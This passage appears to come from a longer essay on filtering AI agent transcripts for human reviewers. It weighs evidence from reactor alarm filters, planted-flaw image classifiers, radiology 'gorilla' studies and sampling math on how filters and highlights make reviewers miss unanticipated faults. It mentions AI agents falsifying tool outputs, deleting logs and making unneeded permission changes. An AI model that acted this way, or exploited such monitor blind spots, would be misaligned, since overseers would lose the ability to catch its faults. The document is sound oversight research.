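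The clearest gain came from a very specific filter. Fink and colleagues hid the alarms that normally accompany a reactor shutdown, and operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a conventional alarm panel. Like the red message in the apartment experiments, the filter relied on advance knowledge, in this case of which alarms a normal shutdown would produce. Listing the normal steps for an AI agent is much harder, because sound ways of doing the same task can differ a great deal.

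One of the operators in that test objected to the filter because the timing of the normal alarms helped crews understand what was happening. The Finnish operators also did not want their system to remove alarms completely, even though they did not notice it hiding anything important in any of the 16 scenarios. One said he favoured maximum processing only on the assumption that its logic was 100% correct.

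The hidden alarms were still available, but operators were reluctant to scroll when an alarm list ran to more than one page, and most stopped scrolling when they were busy. A reviewer who is short of time may likewise leave collapsed steps unopened.

The operators also used routine alarms as evidence that things had gone to plan. After a reactor shutdown, for example, they looked for the alarms that ought to appear, and a system that removed them would have made this check difficult. In the invoice repair, the final test run is a routine step, so a filter that looks for suspicious actions would probably hide it. But a reviewer needs to see it to confirm that the tests passed.

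## Hiding detail when nobody knows what will matter

The filter that halved the operators' misses worked because engineers could list the alarms that a normal reactor shutdown produces. Reviewers of an AI system usually have only a list of faults that someone has already thought of, and the most important fault may not be on it.

### The argument against filtering

The case against hiding detail in an open-ended review goes like this:

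1. A filter needs a rule for what is relevant.
2. People base that rule on faults they have already seen or imagined.
3. A fault that nobody anticipated need not look like any of those.
4. The filter may therefore drop it, and a reviewer who sees only what the filter keeps cannot notice the loss.

A filter needs a rule for choosing what to keep, because random sampling shortens a record but keeps faults and routine steps at the same rate.

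The rule can instead describe what is normal. The shutdown filter did this, so the alarms it left on display could include ones that nobody had predicted. Rules can also come from reading the material. Anthropic's list of features for choosing training transcripts included some that researchers had noticed while studying individual transcripts, though they could add only the features they noticed.

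New faults need not resemble old ones, but this is easy to overstate, because new faults often share signs with old ones. An agent that deceives people in an unfamiliar way may still delete a log or write about avoiding attention. METR's sweep for deception missed the falsified tool outputs, but investigators found them by following up on the sweep's results. The argument holds as long as some important faults lack the familiar signs, but we can't tell from it how many do.

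The last step of the argument holds only if the display doesn't show that something is missing.

### What an unanticipated fault does to the catch rate

In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 items, the filter showed 50, and the reviewer noticed 80% of the faults among them. If the filter's rule is unrelated to a particular fault, the filter has a 5% chance of keeping it. The reviewer then catches that fault 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8), compared with 20% for a reviewer who gets all 1,000 items. A filter can do worse than chance if it removes the fault as routine work. For example, a filter that keeps only code changes would remove the permission change.

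For the faults it was built to find, the same filter raised the catch rate from 20% to 72%. If u is the share of all faults that nobody anticipated, then:

Share of faults caught = (1 − u) × 72% + u × 4%

If u, the share of faults that are unanticipated, is below about 76%, this is above 20% and the filter finds more faults overall.

Counting faults treats them all as equally harmful. If one fault in ten is unanticipated, the filter still reduces total harm unless an unanticipated fault is, on average, more than about 29 times as harmful as an anticipated one. It could be, since people may already have safeguards against the faults they expect. The figures are invented, and a real team would not know u, but the example shows that a filter can be worth using even if it makes reviewers more likely to miss the worst kind of fault.

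### Image models with a planted flaw

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on whether explanations can expose a flaw that the user doesn't know to look for. It introduces them with the example of an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images.

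The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a faulty model, they added a signal to the training images of one class. One signal was the hospital tag "MGH", which they put on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were vertical stripes and a blurred background. All three signals are spurious, meaning they coincide with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task.

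To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers calculated its spurious score:

Spurious score = P(the model picks the class once the signal is added, given that it did not pick it before)

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for at least one signal. A sound model had to score below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that affected the model's answer. Concept scores measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". Training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced an answer.

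For heatmaps, the researchers measured how similar two maps looked, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the scores of four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
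| Cause for concern | The faulty and sound models' maps of an ordinary image | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm | The sound and faulty models' maps of an image with the signal | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

A high score is good on the first measure and bad on the other two. The heatmaps picked out the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but not the blur. They also partly marked the tag for models that ignored it, so a user who suspected the tag could have wrongly concluded that these models relied on it.

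The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. They apply when a user has only ordinary images, and a high score means the faulty model's maps look much like a sound model's. Three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, so their maps did differ from the sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. They may be right, since maps from two sound models could differ just as much, but their tables don't include that comparison.

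The concept scores are the closest match to a filter built from a list. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores exposed the faulty model. When they tested only the bones and joints that a radiologist would inspect, the scores showed no detectable difference between the faulty and sound models. The scores missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. An automatic method for proposing concepts did not solve the problem, because it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and failed for the stripes and the blur.

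The training-image rankings also depended on the user choosing an image that contained the signal. The faulty models even scored better than the sound ones on one common quality measure.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose who would hear about possible spurious signals beforehand. The table shows the median ratings:

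| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it. The researchers conclude that this approach works for visible signals that people already suspect.

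People who got no warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is merely unsure might still approve the model.

The warning may also have helped less than it seems. Among people who saw concept scores, it lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 3 to 2 and for the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap between them stayed at one point. The warning seems to have made people more doubtful in general rather than better at telling faulty models from sound ones, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

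These were image classifiers with one obvious flaw each, and a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning. But a language model has shown a similar gap in a different task. GPT-6 Astra found far more of the false claims in agents' reports when Yang and colleagues told it which kinds to look for. Known answers can also help build a filter, as they did for Sheshadri and colleagues' feature lists, but a team facing an unknown fault has no known answers to use.

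### A reply: the information may be there

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute part of this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare one kind of explanation with another. To show the problem, they made heatmaps out of pure noise, which scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, nearly matching the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

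Their alternative is to train a second model, a classifier, to look at an explanation and say whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. If the classifier is good enough, its average error in bits is approximately:

Error ≈ 1 − D(explanations from faulty models, explanations from sound models)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. A low error therefore means the explanations carry a lot of information about the flaw. The classifiers were rarely good enough for the approximation to hold, so the researchers used plain accuracy. Accuracy with the noise heatmaps was 51%, about the same as guessing (50%).

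Cardozo and colleagues used three signals: a small square, a stripe and noise across the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30.

| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
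| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

The classifier was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps of three-dimensional shapes, even on images that did not contain the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use.

The reply is convincing about the similarity measures, and it shows that explanations can contain information that people don't see. It doesn't show that anyone could use that information to find an unknown flaw. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all had the signal it would later be tested on. It was therefore trained on a signal that was unknown to the people without a warning. A reviewer typically has one model and no labels, so couldn't train a classifier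 this way.

A better test would be to train the classifier on models with the square and the stripe, then try it on models with the noise. If it still recognised the faulty models, new flaws would share detectable signs with old ones, and the case against filtering would be much weaker.

### When a marker points somewhere else

Highlighting can make people miss things that are still in plain view. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an experiment for the US Army in which 16 people, half of them military personnel, searched a hilly landscape projected on the walls around them. They looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines through a simulated helmet display. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier.

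A tenth of the searches also included a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier, but no arrow ever pointed to the device. It stood out more from the background than the other targets did, and participants knew that reporting it took priority.

People found almost all the tanks and soldiers, and the arrows made them much faster at finding mines. But they found the nuclear device only 53% of the time when it was near a tank with an arrow, compared with 72% when it was near a soldier without one. The difference was statistically significant.

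The arrow may not explain the whole difference, because the marked target was always a tank and the unmarked one always a soldier. Each search also ended as soon as the person reported one object, so an arrow that led quickly to the tank left less time to come across the device. A reviewer, by contrast, can keep reading after finding one fault. The device was rare, but everyone had heard about it beforehand, so a fault of a kind that reviewers have never considered could be harder to notice.

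In the Navy experiment with dimmed aircraft, the algorithm looked for the same threats as the users. The arrows in the Army experiment did not help with the most important target.

Surgeons have shown a similar pattern. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on how people concentrating on one thing fail to notice visible but unexpected objects. In one, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head. Those who saw important structures outlined on the picture steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either a loose screw or a misplaced optic nerve. Without the outlines, 12 of 17 noticed at least one.

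In another experiment, 9 of 10 people without guidance noticed a surgical clip, compared with 2 to 4 of 10 in each group with guidance. One of those groups had its guidance on a separate screen, and still only 4 of its 10 members noticed the clip, so drawing over the scene is probably not the only cause. The extra information may also have distracted people.

A third experiment, with 73 surgeons and trainees, found no substantial effect. The participants watched a recorded operation without handling any equipment, which may have left them more attention to spare. Hults and colleagues also point out that several of these experiments had small groups and poorly explained criteria for deciding who had noticed what.

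### A gorilla in full view

Reviewers may still miss an unexpected fault even if every filter and marker is removed. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, in sets of scans. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it.

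According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each set had 100 to 500 images, and the gorilla faded in and out over five of them. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked directly at it. Likewise, a record of which steps of a trace a reviewer opened wouldn't show whether the reviewer noticed what was wrong with them.

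The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright. Hults and colleagues report that people tend to notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are looking for. People who read a whole record therefore also filter it, and may favour familiar kinds of fault much as a written rule does.

A gorilla is also irrelevant to a patient's health, so missing it may be weak evidence that radiologists would miss a disease. In a more realistic experiment, 50 radiologists looked for nodules in chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. They missed both less often than Drew's radiologists missed the gorilla, but two-thirds is still a high miss rate for a mass that could threaten a patient's life.

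People find much more when they know what to look for. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, radiologists doing a routine reading found lesions in 39 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found them in an average of 55.5 patients.

Experience does not reliably keep people from missing the unexpected. Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which 33% of experienced police officers and 58% of trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, but they describe the overall evidence on expertise as mixed. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can even make such misses more likely.

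Radiologists do find problems outside the question they were asked, usually by looking for them. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that they learn what to look for and may have search routines for it. A reviewer could follow a similar routine, for example by checking one action of every type after answering the main question. This would widen the search, though mainly to faults somebody had thought to include.

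### Showing what is unusual

A filter can rank items by how unusual they are, so nobody has to describe the fault in advance. It could well catch the permission change in the invoice repair if agents rarely change permissions while fixing calculations.

Somebody still has to decide how to measure "unusual". The permission change stands out in a count of action types but not in a chart of how long each action took. Anthropic's 99th-percentile rule picks out transcripts with unusually high activity, but only for features its researchers had chosen.

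This kind of filter also misses common faults. In the hand X-rays, the tag appeared throughout one class of training images, so it was normal for that class. METR's team found falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. A display limited to the most unusual 5% could not have shown them all.

Most unusual steps will probably be harmless, so the filter may produce so many false alarms that reviewers stop taking its flags seriously.

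### Sampling what the filter hid

Random samples of the hidden items need no idea of what a fault looks like. If a filter hides N items, K of them are faulty, and a reviewer draws n at random, then:

Chance of drawing at least one faulty item = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one faulty item, the formula reduces to n ÷ N. In the hypothetical audit, the filter hides 950 items:

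| Faulty items among the 950 | Chance with 10 draws | Chance with 54 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 44% |
| 50 | 42% | 95% |

Ten draws are therefore a reasonable way to find something that happens repeatedly, but they are almost useless for finding something that happens only once. To have a 95% chance of drawing one particular item, the reviewer would need to read 903 of the 950.

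The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. If they notice 80% of the faults they are shown, ten extra draws raise the chance of catching a single unanticipated fault from 4% to just under 5%.

Sampling is more useful for testing the filter. METR's random samples of board messages worked for this because a person could tell whether a message concerned the attack. To find an unanticipated fault, reviewers of the sample need time and an open question, such as whether anything in it would surprise the developer. A checklist would have the same limits as the filter, since both cover only what someone thought to look for.

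Sampling separately from each type of action makes rare types more likely to appear in the sample. If the permission change is the only hidden action of its type, drawing one hidden action from every type is certain to include it.

### Planted faults and second filters

A team can test the filter by planting faults and counting how many it keeps. The filter's designer and the reviewers must not know what the faults are. Adebayo and colleagues did this with their spurious signals. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) used a similar design with text in *Don't blink*, asking doctors to interpret four radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*.

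A team can test the filter on hundreds of planted faults, but it is harder to test whether people notice the unexpected. Hults and colleagues point out that only the first unexpected object gives a clean measurement, since people start looking for more once they have seen one. Each reviewer therefore provides only one usable result. In Drew's study, 17% of the 24 radiologists noticed the unexpected object, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 37%.

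Planted faults also cover only the problems that someone thought to plant. A fault that the team discovers after designing its filter is a better test. METR's falsified tool outputs are one example, since none of the original sweeps was looking for them. The share of the 96 transcripts that had already received a high rating for some other reason would directly estimate how often a filter keeps a fault its designers did not expect.

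A second filter helps if it fails in different places. If two filters keep a fault with chances r₁ and r₂, and their misses are independent, then:

Chance that at least one keeps it = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Two filters that each keep half of the faults would together keep 75% if their misses were independent, but the second would add nothing if they always missed the same faults. Two AI models with the same list of concerns may miss nearly the same faults. A filter that reads the agent's messages and one that reads its tool calls are more likely to miss different ones.

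If neither filter's rule is related to the fault, adding the second filter helps very little. When each filter keeps 5% of the items, the two together keep the fault about 10% of the time, and the reviewer has nearly twice as much to read. Drawing 50 more items at random would work about as well.

Hults and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to people by adding reviewers with different expectations or goals. A security specialist might question the permission change that a programmer accepts as part of the repair. The benefit again depends on how differently they look at the record, so giving both the same filtered extract would lose much of it.

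### Listing what was hidden

A display can also state what it has left out. "950 steps hidden" is honest but not much help. A list by type gives the reviewer something to question:

- 610 file reads
- 290 test runs
- 50 permission changes

A reviewer who sees the last line may well ask why a repair needed 50 permission changes, even if nobody designed the filter with permissions in mind. Ten random draws would have had only a 42% chance of including at least one of those changes. The list takes seconds to read, and software can compile it from the log without using the agent's own account of its actions.

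The list's usefulness depends on its categories. If the software counted permission changes as "file operations", the line would read "660 file operations" and give no cause for concern. A reviewer would also be more likely to miss one permission change among hundreds of routine steps than to miss 50. And the list can't reveal a problem within an ordinary type of step, such as a file read in which the agent opened somebody's private records. To catch that, the reviewer needs the file's name as well as the type of action.
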